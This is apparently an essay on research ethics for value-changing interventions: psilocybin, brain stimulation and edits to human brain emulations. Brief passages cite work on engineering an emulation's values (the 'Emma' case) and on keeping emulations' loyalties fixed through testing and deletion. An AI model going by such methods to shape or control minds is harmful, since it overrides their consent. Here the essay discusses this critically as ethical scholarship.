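If the treatment had literally replaced Martin with someone else, the committee would face a different problem. On one theory of numerical identity, people are human animals, so Martin survives as long as the same animal is alive, and no ordinary personality change can threaten his identity.

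Parfit's theory relies instead on psychological connections, such as remembering an event, acting on an earlier intention, or still holding a belief. Someone at one time can be the same person as someone at another time only if overlapping chains of strong connections link them. The connections from one day to the next are strong if there are at least half as many direct connections as hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person.

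This sets a high threshold for ceasing to exist. Martin survives, because he has lost two commitments but kept thousands of memories, beliefs and habits. The nobleman also survives, because his ideals faded over years in which each day was strongly connected to the next. When he asked his wife to think of his later self as someone else, he was expressing how much his ideals mattered to him. Pugh thinks brain stimulation is highly unlikely to break numerical identity, though severe dementia might do so on a psychological theory.

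If a treatment replaced a participant, Martin, with a happier man, Martin would no longer exist. Nothing that happened afterwards could be good or bad for him, so the new man's happiness could not compensate him. A committee would have to compare the outcome with death and could not offset it against relief from depression. It would also have to consider the new man, who had never consented to anything.

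When only narrative identity breaks, the same person survives. The change may be bad for him, but he also receives any later benefits, and he may come to make sense of it. Parfit would have drawn the contrast less sharply, because he thought psychological connection matters more than identity and comes in degrees. On his view, a drastic change could be bad in some of the ways death is, even if the same person survived it.

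### Choosing what one cannot imagine

Even if a committee knows which changes to list, a volunteer may be unable to judge what they would mean for her. The philosopher L. A. Paul raised this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is *epistemically* transformative if you can learn what it is like only by having it, and *personally* transformative if it changes your core preferences or your sense of who you are. Paul is mainly interested in experiences that are both. Her best-known examples are becoming a vampire and having a first child.

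On a standard account of rational choice, people multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. If V(o) is the value of outcome o and P(o) its probability, the expected value is

Σ P(o) × V(o).

Before an epistemically transformative experience, a person can't know V(o), at least as far as it depends on what living through the outcome is like. A personally transformative experience changes what the person values, so there is also the question of whether to use their V from before or after the change. Exact probabilities would solve neither problem. A woman might know that 80 per cent of mothers are satisfied and still not know what motherhood would be like for her, or why she should follow preferences she doesn't yet have.

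Paul suggests that people can still choose to have children, or another such experience, because they want to discover who they will become. This reasonably explains why someone might travel or marry, but people with depression usually join a psilocybin trial because they want to stop being depressed.

### Does informed consent fail?

Jacobs applies Paul's argument to psychedelic therapy by separating two functions of informed consent. First, consent authorises doctors to do something that would otherwise violate the patient's rights. Second, the consent process should help the patient choose a treatment that fits her own values. A Jehovah's Witness who unknowingly agrees to an operation involving a blood transfusion has made a mistake that this process should have prevented.

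Jacobs thinks psychedelic therapy can meet the standard for the first function, at least with enhanced consent, but not for the second. People can authorise something without knowing how it will turn out, as they do when they marry. But a patient cannot weigh a possible new outlook against her values if she cannot know what it would be like to have that outlook, and if the treatment might replace those values.

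He cites a trial of psilocybin for smokers who had averaged 18 cigarettes a day and had each tried to quit about seven times. Those who quit often said afterwards that quitting, their reason for joining the trial, was one of the least important effects.

Jacobs argues that nobody can require informed consent in the full sense here, because it is impossible. He would still allow the therapy, but he would keep the ordinary protections against deception and coercion, add enhanced disclosure, and tell patients plainly that they are taking a leap of faith. He would also prefer another name for the procedure, such as "reflective commitment".

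He identifies a real gap, but it matters less to a committee than he suggests. The Common Rule requires researchers to give participants the information a reasonable person would want when deciding. Where appropriate, researchers must also warn that a procedure may involve risks nobody can yet foresee. Neither requirement implies that participants must be able to imagine how every outcome would feel. If they had to, hardly anyone could consent to a first operation under general anaesthetic.

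A devout woman who cannot imagine life as an atheist can still give or refuse consent according to her values. She can decide that a moderate chance of relief is not worth risking her faith. For that, she only needs to know roughly how large the risk is, which she could learn from better trials.

The only direct evidence on how people experience this decision comes from the interviews reported in *A Transformative Trip?* with 26 people who had attended psychedelic retreats. They said they had felt able to decide, partly because they had looked for information beforehand. But they were all interviewed after the experience, and people who are delighted with the result may overestimate how well they understood what they were choosing.

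### Wanting to leave a bad state

Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, accepts Jacobs's demanding standard for the sake of argument and replies that many patients meet it. Even if they don't know what psilocybin will be like, they know very well what their depression is like and that they want to escape it.

He compares them with a man in Paul's book who was born blind and became a saxophonist. The man values his music and his way of life, and both depend on his blindness. An operation that gave him sight might improve his life or destroy what he loves about it, and he has no good way of telling which. A severely depressed patient, by contrast, does not want to preserve the outlook that depression has given her.

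Villiger also draws on Rachel McKinnon's argument about gender transition. For many trans people, staying as they are almost certainly means being unhappy, while transition might lead to happiness. Someone in this position can have good reason to choose transition without knowing exactly what it would be like.

To extend the argument to psychedelic therapy, Villiger needs evidence that improvement is likely and serious deterioration is rare. He cites a meta-analysis in which 57 per cent of patients with depression responded to psilocybin. He also cites two groups of research participants, 250 in Baltimore and 110 in Switzerland, of whom only 0.9 per cent had negative symptoms after the session. Taken at face value, these figures would make the treatment worth trying unless getting worse was more than about 60 times as bad as improving was good.

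The figures are less favourable than they look. Some of the 57 per cent would have improved without the drug, and counts of negative symptoms could easily miss a change like Martin's. Jacobs reports a pooled analysis of early psilocybin studies in which 5 per cent of participants said their values had changed for the worse and 18 per cent said they had changed for the better. For relationships, the figures were 7 and 25 per cent. Participants judged these changes by their later values, so someone who had happily abandoned a commitment would probably have counted that as an improvement.

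If the risk of a bad change is closer to 5 per cent, the treatment is still worth trying unless a bad change is more than about 11 times as bad as recovery is good. A patient whom nothing else has helped could reasonably accept that risk. But Villiger compares the treatment with staying ill, and many patients have other treatments left to try. For them, he would need to show that psilocybin is better than the alternatives, including those less likely to alter their values.

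Someone can also want to leave a bad state without wanting to lose everything in it. Martin hated his depression, but he visited his brother all through it. His wish to recover gave him a reason to accept a treatment that might change his outlook on the future, but no reason to want to lose his loyalty to his brother. Villiger says that the transformation is part of how psychedelic therapy works, but allows that some aspects of it may not be. A consent form should therefore distinguish the changes that researchers think help patients recover from those that merely accompany recovery.

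### Does this cover healthy volunteers?

Villiger restricts his argument to people who suffer deeply. He doubts that it covers many smokers, because the quitters who came to see quitting as unimportant had probably not suffered much from their addiction. Healthy volunteers are even less likely to meet his condition, since they have no illness to escape and many like their lives as they are. In this respect they are more like the saxophonist than the depressed patient.

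Villiger does not discuss whether healthy people can consent on some other basis. One possibility is Paul's idea of choosing to discover who one will become. A curious volunteer might want that, and she would lose little by refusing, whereas a desperate patient may feel she has no choice. The volunteer's consent may therefore be freer than the patient's, even though she has less to gain.

A person could also rely on statistics. Villiger uses what Paul calls "reflective replacement", in which someone replaces her own attempt to imagine an outcome with scientific evidence about how people value it. For example, she can decline heroin on the evidence, without trying it. The evidence about psilocybin in healthy people is much less decisive than the evidence against heroin. It is favourable on the whole, but it comes mostly from volunteers who wanted to take the drug and judged the results afterwards.

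A healthy volunteer can still authorise the risk in Jacobs's first sense. But if the study offers her no medical benefit, a possible change in her values has to be reasonable in relation to the knowledge the researchers hope to gain. The committee therefore has reason to accept less risk of lasting change in healthy volunteers than in patients, and to ask for good evidence from patients first. Ana is also a healthy volunteer. Her wish to concentrate better gives her a reason to accept the edit, but she is not desperate to escape her present life.

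### Does the lasting change come later?

Caporuscio (2026), in *The trip is not the transformation*, questions whether a single session transforms people. She compares lasting change to falling in love, which takes a first conversation, a dinner, and many later decisions to call again. On her view, the drug gives someone a vivid new way of seeing things, and any lasting change then comes through choices that person makes while sober. The person who signed the consent form is still making those choices, so the consent still counts. The abstract of Caporuscio's journal article, *Transient or transformative?* (2026), limits this account to "most" changes that follow psychedelics.

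If she is right, the consent form need not be the only safeguard. A participant who begins to lose interest in her marriage would have weeks or months to notice and reconsider, and the team could help her do so.

Caporuscio supports her view with a study of ayahuasca retreats in which friends and family did not see the transformation that participants reported. In another ayahuasca study, however, acquaintances did report lower neuroticism. *Psilocybin and ayahuasca in treatment-resistant depression*, a review, leaves open whether the personality changes seen after psychedelic use are lasting. Caporuscio's opening example also fits her view poorly. A man who had drunk since he was 17 found alcohol "irrelevant" after a single session. He may have needed many later decisions to stay sober, but his desires seem to have changed at once.

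A person who chooses while sober may still be choosing by values the drug has changed. If psilocybin has already weakened someone's attachment to her husband, each decision to spend less time with him may be calm and voluntary but still an effect of the drug. Caporuscio's argument is a stronger defence of consent when people get a new idea and then decide what to do about it than when the drug changes what they find worth doing.

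### Can an earlier instruction bind a changed person?

A worried participant might try to protect her values as the nobleman did. Before joining, she could write, "If I stop caring about my family, end the treatment, whatever I say then." The case becomes difficult if she later does stop caring about them and wants to continue.

The best-known debate about such instructions concerns dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. She enjoyed peanut-butter sandwiches, painted the same picture repeatedly and read mysteries, apparently in no particular page order. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, while still competent, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He argued that they should respect it, because people care about more than pleasant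 experiences. They also have "critical interests" in what their lives amount to as a whole, and he thought the competent Margo was the right person to judge hers.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed. She argued in 1995 that many people don't plan their lives as coherent wholes, and that someone who writes such an instruction may know little about what life with dementia will be like. The woman in front of the doctors is enjoying her life, and she can no longer understand the reasons for letting her die. Dresser thought the woman's present interests should count for more than Dworkin allowed.

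Dresser's objection about ignorance resembles Paul's argument. A volunteer who writes an instruction before taking psilocybin cannot know what her new outlook will be like. But the instruction is still good evidence of what she cared about, and she may have known the value of her family very well.

Sabine Müller and colleagues defend advance directives partly because these let patients exercise their autonomy. Pugh objects that this assumes the patient is still the same person. If a large enough change made her a different person, the directive could harm someone who had never agreed to it. This problem hardly arises in current trials, because participants change far less than that.

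More importantly, most trial participants can still decide for themselves, unlike Margo. Dworkin gave her earlier wishes authority because she had lost the capacity to judge her life as a whole. Martin still has that capacity. He understands his choices, remembers his old commitments and can explain, however poorly, why he gave them up. Dworkin's argument therefore doesn't support overriding him.

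Psychiatric patients sometimes make Ulysses contracts. While well, a woman with bipolar disorder might instruct her doctors to treat her in hospital during a future manic episode even if she then refuses. In a survey published by Tania Gergel and colleagues in 2021, 82 per cent of 565 people with bipolar disorder supported such arrangements. Most supporters explained that illness distorts their thinking. They expected to regain their usual judgement and be glad that someone had protected them in the meantime.

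This justification fits mania caused by a stimulator, which can take away a patient's judgement until doctors change the settings. The Dutch patient's doctors relied on something similar when they followed the choice he had made with his stimulation off. But the justification does not fit a participant who keeps her judgement and comes to value different things. Her old values may never return, so she may never thank the team for ignoring her wishes.

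An earlier instruction also should not bind someone to remain in a study. Participants have a right to leave at any time, and that right would be worthless if a researcher could use an old signature to keep them in.

An earlier instruction to stop has more force, because participants have no matching right to make researchers continue. Suppose a trial offers two doses of psilocybin, and a woman writes beforehand that she does not want the second if the first has weakened her faith. It does, and she now eagerly asks for the second dose. The team should remind her what she wrote and may decline to give her the drug. Declining forces nothing on her and leaves her free to live by her new beliefs.

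Switching off a brain stimulator against a competent patient's wishes is much harder to justify. Her illness would probably return, and the team would be altering her brain to restore values she no longer holds.

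## Which of these methods still work for an emulated subject?

If a research team regretted an edit to an emulation, it could load a copy saved beforehand. The team could also run edited and unedited copies side by side to see what the same person would have been like without the edit. Doctors can do neither for a patient with electrodes in her brain or a volunteer who has taken psilocybin. Both techniques would help with problems that committees already have, but each also creates a new way to harm a conscious person.

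### What writers on emulation say about edits

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example: someone who pinches an emulated mouse's simulated tail shows the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real one. A committee could extend the principle to people. If it would not let researchers use an electrode to weaken a woman's attachment to her friends, it should be just as reluctant to let them do so by editing her emulation. The analogy doesn't help if the committee can't agree about the electrode.

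Sandberg also worries about accidents and abuse. Live Science reports his view that a flawed scan might produce a damaged emulation, which we would have a duty to look after. In a talk covered by Gizmodo, he described emulations as vulnerable to destructive editing, copying and instant erasure. In *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski treats the ethical problems this vulnerability creates more as a matter of designing good institutions than of individual ethics.

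In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) forecasts a society in which emulations do most of the work. He expects rather little editing, because he assumes that brains will still be poorly understood and that engineers can therefore make only "a limited set of tweaks". In Horgan's interview, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he adds that emulations would inherit their desires from human brains and want mostly what humans want. Employers in this society get the temperaments they need mainly by copying people who already have them. Hanson expects the most successful emulations to be extraverted and agreeable, among other things, and Ana's edit might reduce both traits.

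Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects much more experimentation. Programmers could alter an emulation's software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He thinks most of these alterations would leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, while a few would make it more productive. Experimenters could try many alterations on copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest.

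Shulman's discussion of motives is mostly about how an organisation could keep them fixed. It could save an emulation whose loyalties it had checked through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Every copy made from that file would start with the same loyalties, and if each copy agreed to be deleted after a limited time, its loyalties would have little time to change. He also warns that fierce competition could force the spread of edits that raise productivity but increase the risk of insanity or a change of values.

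In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) list tentative claims that they do not fully endorse. They expect that programmers could directly rewrite a digital mind's goals and reward system. This could help people break addictions, keep promises, become more virtuous and enjoy life more. But a person might accept a change without foreseeing its drawbacks, and then be unwilling to reverse it because her new motives lead her to keep it.

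The most detailed story about editing an emulation is in Bradley and Saad (2025), *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. A company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of people, then trains her to be safe and useful. When she has thoughts the company does not want, it adjusts her parameters until they stop. She ends up holding her new values "in a way that feels authentic" and is averse to reflecting on them. Bradley and Saad call this brainwashing, and count it among ten ways in which the company wrongs her. Ana is much better off than Emma, because the researchers ask her first and tell her the truth. But Emma's story illustrates that someone can sincerely hold a value that an engineer put there.

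### Ana's edit, step by step

No human emulation exists, so no committee has assessed an edit to one. Applying the four steps of Rid and colleagues' method to Ana is therefore an extrapolation, and the resulting grades and numbers are only illustrative. Her edit would help her concentrate for longer by weakening the reward she gets from other people's company.

A committee would begin by listing the possible harms. The usual physical ones don't apply, since nobody cuts or injects Ana. The first mental harm is that she would enjoy company less, which is the effect the edit relies on. She may then come to care less about her friends and about fairness. A clumsy edit might weaken reward in general, so that she enjoyed music and work as little as she enjoyed her friends. She might also stop noticing such losses, or stop wanting to do anything about them.

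Bradley and Saad suggest that an emulation with an unusual psychology might suffer "alien harms", which nobody can list because humans cannot undergo or even imagine them. This is a greater worry for Emma, whom the company adjusts for millions of subjective years, than for Ana, a faithful copy of one woman. It would become more serious for Ana if further edits took her outside the normal human range.

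The table grades each harm by the values Ana holds before the edit.

| Possible harm | Likelihood | Magnitude | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less pleasure in company | Almost certain | Small to moderate | Becoming less outgoing with age |
| Caring less about her friends | Unknown | Moderate to significant | Drifting apart after a move |
| Caring less about fairness | Unknown | Significant | Growing cynical in a job |
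| Less pleasure in everything | Unknown | Major | A long depression |
| Not noticing a loss, or not minding it | Unknown | Makes the others worse | No clear one |

A committee would lack an estimate of how likely the edit is to cause harm. Rid and colleagues could estimate the dangers of an allergy test because doctors had recorded the results of many such tests. Nobody has edited a human emulation, and rates from other treatments do not apply to it. The closest human evidence comes from the Amsterdam patients with OCD, whose electrodes also acted on reward and who did not think their values had changed. But they were recovering from a severe illness, and their treatment was not meant to make them enjoy company less, as this edit is. Shulman's view that most software alterations would cause impairment is a reasonable guess about experiments in general, but it gives no rate for this one.

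Magnitude is easier to assess, because the team can ask Ana which characteristics she would most hate to lose, as Merner and colleagues asked Parkinson's patients. A woman who dislikes parties but has three close friends may care very little about her general sociability but a great deal about those friends.

The magnitude of a harm also depends on how long it lasts, so the committee has to decide whether to measure duration in the subject's time or the laboratory's. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, and Hanson expects a typical emulation to run about 1,000 times as fast as a human. Rid and colleagues rate a month of insomnia as a moderate harm. At Hanson's speed, Ana would experience the full month in 43 minutes of laboratory time.

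### What is daily life for an emulation?

The committee has several possible comparators and no agreed way to choose among them. One is the daily life of other emulations. In Hanson's society, most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task, and most fear that thieves will steal their minds and torture or enslave them. A committee that used such lives as its standard could approve almost anything. The usual alternative is the general population, which for Ana presumably means human beings. But Ana can't catch a cold or break her leg skiing, so many of the risks in Rid and colleagues' table are not risks she already runs.

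An emulation's speed also complicates the comparison. On plausible assumptions about personality scores, about 3 per cent of adults lose a full standard deviation of sociability over seven years. At 1,000 times human speed, Ana lives through seven years in about two and a half days. A loss that large between Monday and Thursday would look alarming to the laboratory, although for Ana it would be an uncommon result of growing seven years older. Her own time is the fairer measure of normal change, because it is the time in which she has experiences and can reconsider things.

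Calendar time still matters for supervision. If a monitor took a day to respond to an alarm, Ana would have lived with the problem for nearly three subjective years. An annual review would come after a thousand subjective years. Hanson thinks that within a few subjective centuries, emulations would become too inflexible to compete for work, so Ana might have retired long before the committee looked at her case again.

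The simplest solution is to run Ana at human speed during the study. In the talk that Gizmodo covered, Sandberg raised the idea of a right to run in real time, and the study gives a scientific reason to respect it. At 1,000 times human speed, a friend who took an hour to answer a message would seem to Ana to have taken six weeks. Ana's friendships might fade for that reason alone, and the team could wrongly blame the edit.

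The other comparator in the federal definition, routine examinations, is not much help. Blood tests don't apply to Ana, and although engineers might regularly check her files for errors, reading a file doesn't change her. Any lasting change to her values would therefore exceed that standard. But if routine maintenance came to include small corrections to an emulation's parameters, researchers could argue that edits were part of a routine examination and use those corrections to justify more edits.

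On this assessment, Ana's edit is above minimal risk, and a committee should probably refuse it for now. One harm is almost certain, because the edit works by causing it. The committee cannot estimate how likely the other harms are, and Ana has no illness for the edit to treat. But it would be refusing because it lacks evidence, not because the edit has been proved dangerous. The team might reply that it could restore Ana from a saved copy if anything went wrong, or try the edit on a copy first.

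### Is a saved copy a way back?

Hanson expects that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. The team could therefore have a complete record of Ana from just before the edit, including every connection.

However, loading the file would not help the woman who had lived with the edit. Let w be Ana's parameters before the edit, d the change the edit makes, and L the changes from everything she learns afterwards. Some months later, her parameters are roughly w + d + L. The team can then reverse the edit in two ways.

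- It can load the saved copy, which leaves w. This removes the edit, but also every memory and skill that Ana has gained since.
- It can subtract the edit, which leaves w + L. Ana keeps her memories and, in principle, regains her old pleasure in company.

Subtraction is less reliable than restoring the saved copy because L developed while d was in place. Ana may have formed solitary habits and lost touch with a friend, and other connections in her brain may have adjusted to the weaker reward. Returning the reward to its old strength would give her a combination of traits and habits she has never had. Switching off a brain stimulator has a similar drawback. Only restoring the saved copy reverses the change completely, but it erases more of Ana's life the longer the team waits.

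Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes Hanson's opinion that deleting a copy made a few hours ago would usually be "a rather small loss". Shulman similarly writes that, on views of identity that emphasise psychological similarity, replacing an emulation with a copy from the night before might be no worse than forgetting a night of carousing. Many people would accept such a loss to undo a bad edit. But if the team restored Ana from a copy made ten years earlier, she might have no memory of her husband.

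The edited Ana may also object. She enjoys her long, quiet days of work, and the team is proposing to end her existence and run someone else in her place. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that she dies. Those who think the person survives could still doubt that the edited Ana would survive restoration, because teletransportation preserves a person's latest memories and values, while loading an old copy discards them.

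Bradley and Saad hold that deleting a copy of a person without leaving a remnant normally wrongs her seriously. They think keeping backups is not enough to solve this, because someone must decide when to make them and ensure that nobody eventually deletes them.

The team could pause the edited Ana instead of deleting her. But it might never start her again, and Live Science reports that Sandberg has raised questions about the status of inactive copies. The team could also start the saved copy and let the edited Ana continue. Neither woman's existence would end, but both would expect to live in the same home and keep the same friends.

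A competent patient can refuse to have her stimulator switched off, and the edited Ana should be able to refuse restoration too. The committee should therefore not accept "we can always restore her" as proof that an edit is reversible. It could accept a narrower plan. For example, the team might promise to load the saved copy if a listed fault appeared within the first hour, and Ana could agree beforehand to lose that hour.

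Bostrom and Shulman suggest a different use for saved copies, which is to let an earlier state of a digital mind observe the effects of a modification and then approve or veto it. This would help with manufactured approval, because the saved Ana has not had the edit that makes solitude pleasant. But it would give her earlier values the final say, even if the edited Ana had good reasons for her new ones. The saved Ana would not be a neutral judge either, because the team may let her resume her life if she vetoes the edit but have no further reason to run her if she approves it.

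### Matched copies

In a human trial, nobody can observe how a participant would have turned out without the treatment, so researchers compare her with other people and rely on averages. With an emulation, they could start two copies from the same file, edit one, and compare the two after three months. Both copies would have the same upbringing and begin with the same mood and hopes for the study.

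The unedited copy would also help with response shift, because the edit has not altered her standards. If the edited copy calls herself "very caring", the team can describe the edited copy's conduct to the unedited one and ask what she would call it.

One edited and one unedited copy would not be enough, because even two unedited copies would drift apart as small differences grew. The team would need several of each to learn how much copies vary even without the edit. Suppose unedited copies typically end up 4 points apart on a scale of concern for others. A 5-point gap between an edited and an unedited copy would then be weak evidence that the edit had an effect, but a 15-point gap would be hard to explain without the edit.

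Copies could also show whether a treatment changes someone directly or through its benefits, a question that researchers on brain stimulation have struggled to answer. If the edited Ana neglected her friends, she might be enjoying their company less, or she might now be absorbed in her work all day. The team could improve a third copy's concentration in some other way, without changing how much she enjoys company. If the third copy neglected her friends just as much as the edited Ana did, reduced enjoyment would probably not be the cause.

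But a thousand copies of Ana are not a thousand volunteers. Let B be the variance of the edit's effect between people, and W its variance between copies of the same person. If the team tests k copies of each of m people, the variance of its estimate of the average effect is

B/m + W/(mk).

Extra copies of one person reduce only the error that comes from variation between copies. If the standard deviation of the effect is 5 points between people and 4 points between copies of one person, a thousand copies of Ana still leave a standard error of about 5 points in the estimated average effect across people. One copy each of thirty people reduces it to about 1.2. Ana's copies would give her excellent evidence about her own prospects but little about the next volunteer's.

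The copies must also have different experiences. If the software contains no randomness, two identical copies with identical inputs will do the same thing, and the second will add no information.

### Who bears the risk?

The team has to edit someone to get this evidence. If Ana asks the team to try the edit on a copy of her first, two women will remember volunteering, and one will be edited so that the other can find out whether the edit is safe. The edited copy is as conscious as Ana and can lose as much, so the test reduces the risk to Ana by placing it on someone else.

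Suppose the edit goes badly for one copy in ten. If the team edits Ana directly, she has a 10 per cent chance of being worse off. If it edits copies one after another and stops at the first bad result, it will edit ten on average, and the last one will be worse off. If harm to a copy matters as much as harm to Ana, testing on copies is worse than editing her directly when only she wants the edit. Testing could reduce the total number of people harmed if more than ten others would otherwise have had the edit untested.

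Even then, the benefits go to people other than the one harmed. Bradley and Saad make this point about compensation. If someone steals from you, their generous gift to a stranger does not repair the wrong. Similarly, a safer edit for Ana does not compensate a copy who lost her attachments in the test.

Many of Hanson's emulations would disagree. They think of a copy that ends after a short task as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, and do not call its ending a death. Someone with this attitude might gladly be the copy who has the edit. But three months is much longer than the tasks Hanson has in mind, many of which take about an hour. By then, the copy may have plans of her own and no longer think of her ending as forgetting.

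A committee would therefore need to know what will happen to the copies when the study ends. Shulman's experimenters delete failures to free up computing power. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations among the field's ethical issues. If Sandberg is right that we would have a duty to look after damaged emulations, the team should set aside money to run and care for any copy that the edit harms. This would be like agreeing in advance who will replace the batteries in a brain stimulator.

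Bostrom and Shulman point out another danger of matched copies. Experiments on exact copies could reveal a mind's psychological weaknesses, and someone could use the results to manipulate every other copy. A team that learned which edits Ana would notice would also know which edits it could make without her noticing.

### Edits that remove the wish to stop

Committees rely on participants' right to leave a study as a safeguard, because someone who is suffering will usually want to leave. Ana would still have that right after her edit, but the edit could make it useless as a safeguard. Her friends are the people most likely to notice that she has grown cold, and the edit makes it easier for her to ignore their messages. If she does read them, she may not care much that her friends are hurt.

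Other edits could have this effect more directly, by making someone content with whatever happens or less inclined to examine herself. Emma's company deliberately gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. A research team might do something similar by accident if it did not know everything a reward system does. Bostrom and Shulman warn especially against permanent early changes that "could mistakenly eliminate the will to reverse them".

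The team could test for this loss by describing 20 imaginary studies to an edited and an unedited copy. In each study, a participant has begun to lose interest in her family, and the team would ask each copy whether it would leave in her place. Suppose the unedited copy says it would leave 15 of the studies and the edited copy only 6. If other pairs of copies gave similar results, the committee could no longer treat Ana's decision to stay as a sign that all was well. The test would be imperfect, since people do not always act as they say they would, but it would give the committee a measurable endpoint.

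Repeated edits make the problem worse. Bradley and Saad ask how a company could get Emma's consent to a process that engineers her consent, when she can't give it until after the process. Ana does not have this problem with her first edit, because she agrees to it before her mind has been edited, but that edit may influence her decision about a second.

Suppose Ana has ten edits over several years, and each lowers her sociability by 0.2 standard deviations. Each time, she compares the expected result with how she is now and finds the difference small. If she began at the average, she will end up less sociable than about 98 per cent of people. Before the first edit, she might have been appalled by that outcome. A committee reviewing the tenth edit should therefore compare the expected result with Ana as she was before the first.

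### Could edits be easier to review than drugs?

Arguably, committees would find edits easier to judge than drugs or electrodes. A pill can affect much of the brain, and current from an electrode can spread. An edit directly changes only listed parameters, and a log can record their old and new values. Every participant can receive exactly the planned change. A sham edit would also be more convincing than the placebo in a psilocybin trial, which participants easily recognise.

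Researchers could also inspect the emulation's software directly. Shulman expects this to help reveal an emulation's loyalties, and Hanson thinks archived copies would make it easier for courts to establish what someone knew and intended. Ana's team might be able to show that her reward response to a friend's message had fallen by 30 per cent, as planned, while her response to a stranger in distress had stayed the same, a kind of information no committee has ever had about a drug.

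These are real advantages, but the committee cannot learn from a precise record of the team's changes alone how they will affect Ana's life. The log might list two million altered connections, and perhaps nobody could say which of them affected her sense of fairness. A precise change can also have widespread effects. Bradley and Saad think that disabling Emma's pain centre might spare her some suffering but would probably impair her in other ways. They compare this to the difficulty of changing how a language model works in only one narrow domain.

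Researchers who examine an emulation's internal activity would still need questionnaires, reports from friends and records of what people do. They can't recognise loyalty in a pattern of activity until they have learned which patterns go with loyal behaviour.

The argument is stronger for the hundredth use of an edit than for the first, because later teams could repeat a logged edit exactly, which researchers cannot do with a psilocybin experience. They could combine results from many volunteers and eventually estimate the likelihoods that are missing for Ana, but only if earlier teams had recorded what happened to people's friendships as carefully as they recorded the edit's parameters.

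## What safeguards have been proposed, and may effects on other people count?

A committee that worries about a study's effect on personality can attach conditions to its approval. In some places, the law also requires certain brain operations to go before a specialist body. People disagree about how strict these safeguards should be and whether they should protect anyone besides the participant.

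### Is ordinary review enough?

One view is that ethics committees need no special procedure, as long as researchers list the possible changes, measure them and tell participants about them. Müller, van Oosterhout and colleagues (2022) come close to this view in *Concerns About Psychiatric Neurosurgery and How They Can Be Overcome*. They point out that experience and illness alter people's personalities anyway, and that treating a severe psychiatric disorder may restore a personality the disorder had changed. They care mainly about whether a change is good or bad. They consider it ethically problematic if it is against the patient's will, harms the patient or someone else, reduces the patient's capacity for autonomy, or diminishes valuable abilities.

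The best argument for this view is that treating such research as exceptional can prevent it from ever producing good evidence. In one survey, a third of psychiatrists considered psychiatric neurosurgery dangerous, and surgeons complain that psychiatrists are reluctant to refer patients. Trials therefore recruit too few people to give clear results, and the unclear results justify further doubt. The pool is already small. By one estimate, only 184 Americans with OCD are good candidates for surgery each year. Müller and colleagues put the suicide rate in treatment-resistant depression at nearly 15 per cent. An extra hurdle that delayed a useful treatment would also do harm that no committee would see.

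One reassuring study examined OCD patients whose doctors had destroyed a little brain tissue with focused radiation. Those who responded to the treatment became less neurotic and more extraverted, and the researchers found no harmful effects on personality.

But this view relies on measurements that few researchers have made. Müller and colleagues say that knowledge about personality change after psychiatric neurosurgery is largely anecdotal, partly because suitable instruments are lacking. They recommend a public registry of all patients, follow-up for at least 5 to 10 years, and a temporary loss of public funding for institutions that fail to report. The 1977 commission on psychosurgery had already called for a registry, and an international expert group later did the same, but 45 years after the commission's report there still wasn't one.

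### Should a special body decide?

In the Australian state of Victoria, nobody may perform neurosurgery for mental illness without permission from the Mental Health Tribunal. The Victorian Department of Health's *Neurosurgery for mental illness* explains the procedure. The patient must personally consent in writing, and no parent or guardian can do it for her. Her psychiatrist then applies to the tribunal, which has 30 business days to decide whether the operation will benefit her. It must consider:

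- whether the surgery is likely to cure the illness or relieve its symptoms;
- what will probably happen to her without it;
- which other beneficial treatments are reasonably available, and what she thinks of them;
- the discomfort, risks and expected side effects, and what she thinks of those.

If the tribunal is not satisfied, it must refuse. The psychiatrist reports the outcome to the state's chief psychiatrist within three months of an operation, and again between 9 and 12 months after it.

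Victoria's definition of neurosurgery includes electrodes that stimulate the brain without destroying tissue. The Mental Health Tribunal's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) records five applications for neurosurgery, all from one Melbourne hospital for DBS in OCD. The tribunal granted all five. The hospital may choose its patients carefully, or the tribunal may rarely refuse. The tribunal did refuse 90 of 749 applications to give adults electroconvulsive treatment, but most often because the patients could decide for themselves, which would not be a reason to refuse neurosurgery.

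Other places have similar arrangements. WAtoday (2017) reported that in Queensland, the panel that heard psychosurgery applications included specialists from the national colleges of psychiatrists and surgeons. Primary Care Notebook's *Section 57 (Mental Health Act)* explains that in England and Wales, an independent doctor must consult a nurse and another professional involved in the patient's care who is neither a nurse nor a doctor.

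The strongest argument for special review is that it considers each participant individually. A tribunal can ask a man whether he understands that he may come to care less about his brother, while an ethics committee approves a protocol and may never meet a participant. A tribunal that hears every case in a state can also learn from earlier ones, whereas an ordinary committee might see one such trial in a decade.

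However, none of Victoria's four considerations mentions personality or values, so the tribunal would have to treat a change in either as a side effect. The second report is also due within a year, so it could miss changes that appear later. The Dutch patient who had to choose between mania and immobility became manic three years after his operation.

Whether a treatment gets special review usually depends on the technique, which is a poor guide to the risk. Victoria's rules on neurosurgery do not cover psilocybin, and presumably do not cover DBS for Parkinson's disease. English law is broader in one respect, because section 57 also covers hormone implants that reduce men's sex drive, which change what a man wants without brain surgery. In Scotland, the special safeguards cover operations that destroy brain tissue, but ministers can extend them to other treatments, according to *Designated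 medical practitioners*, part of the official notes on Scottish mental health law.

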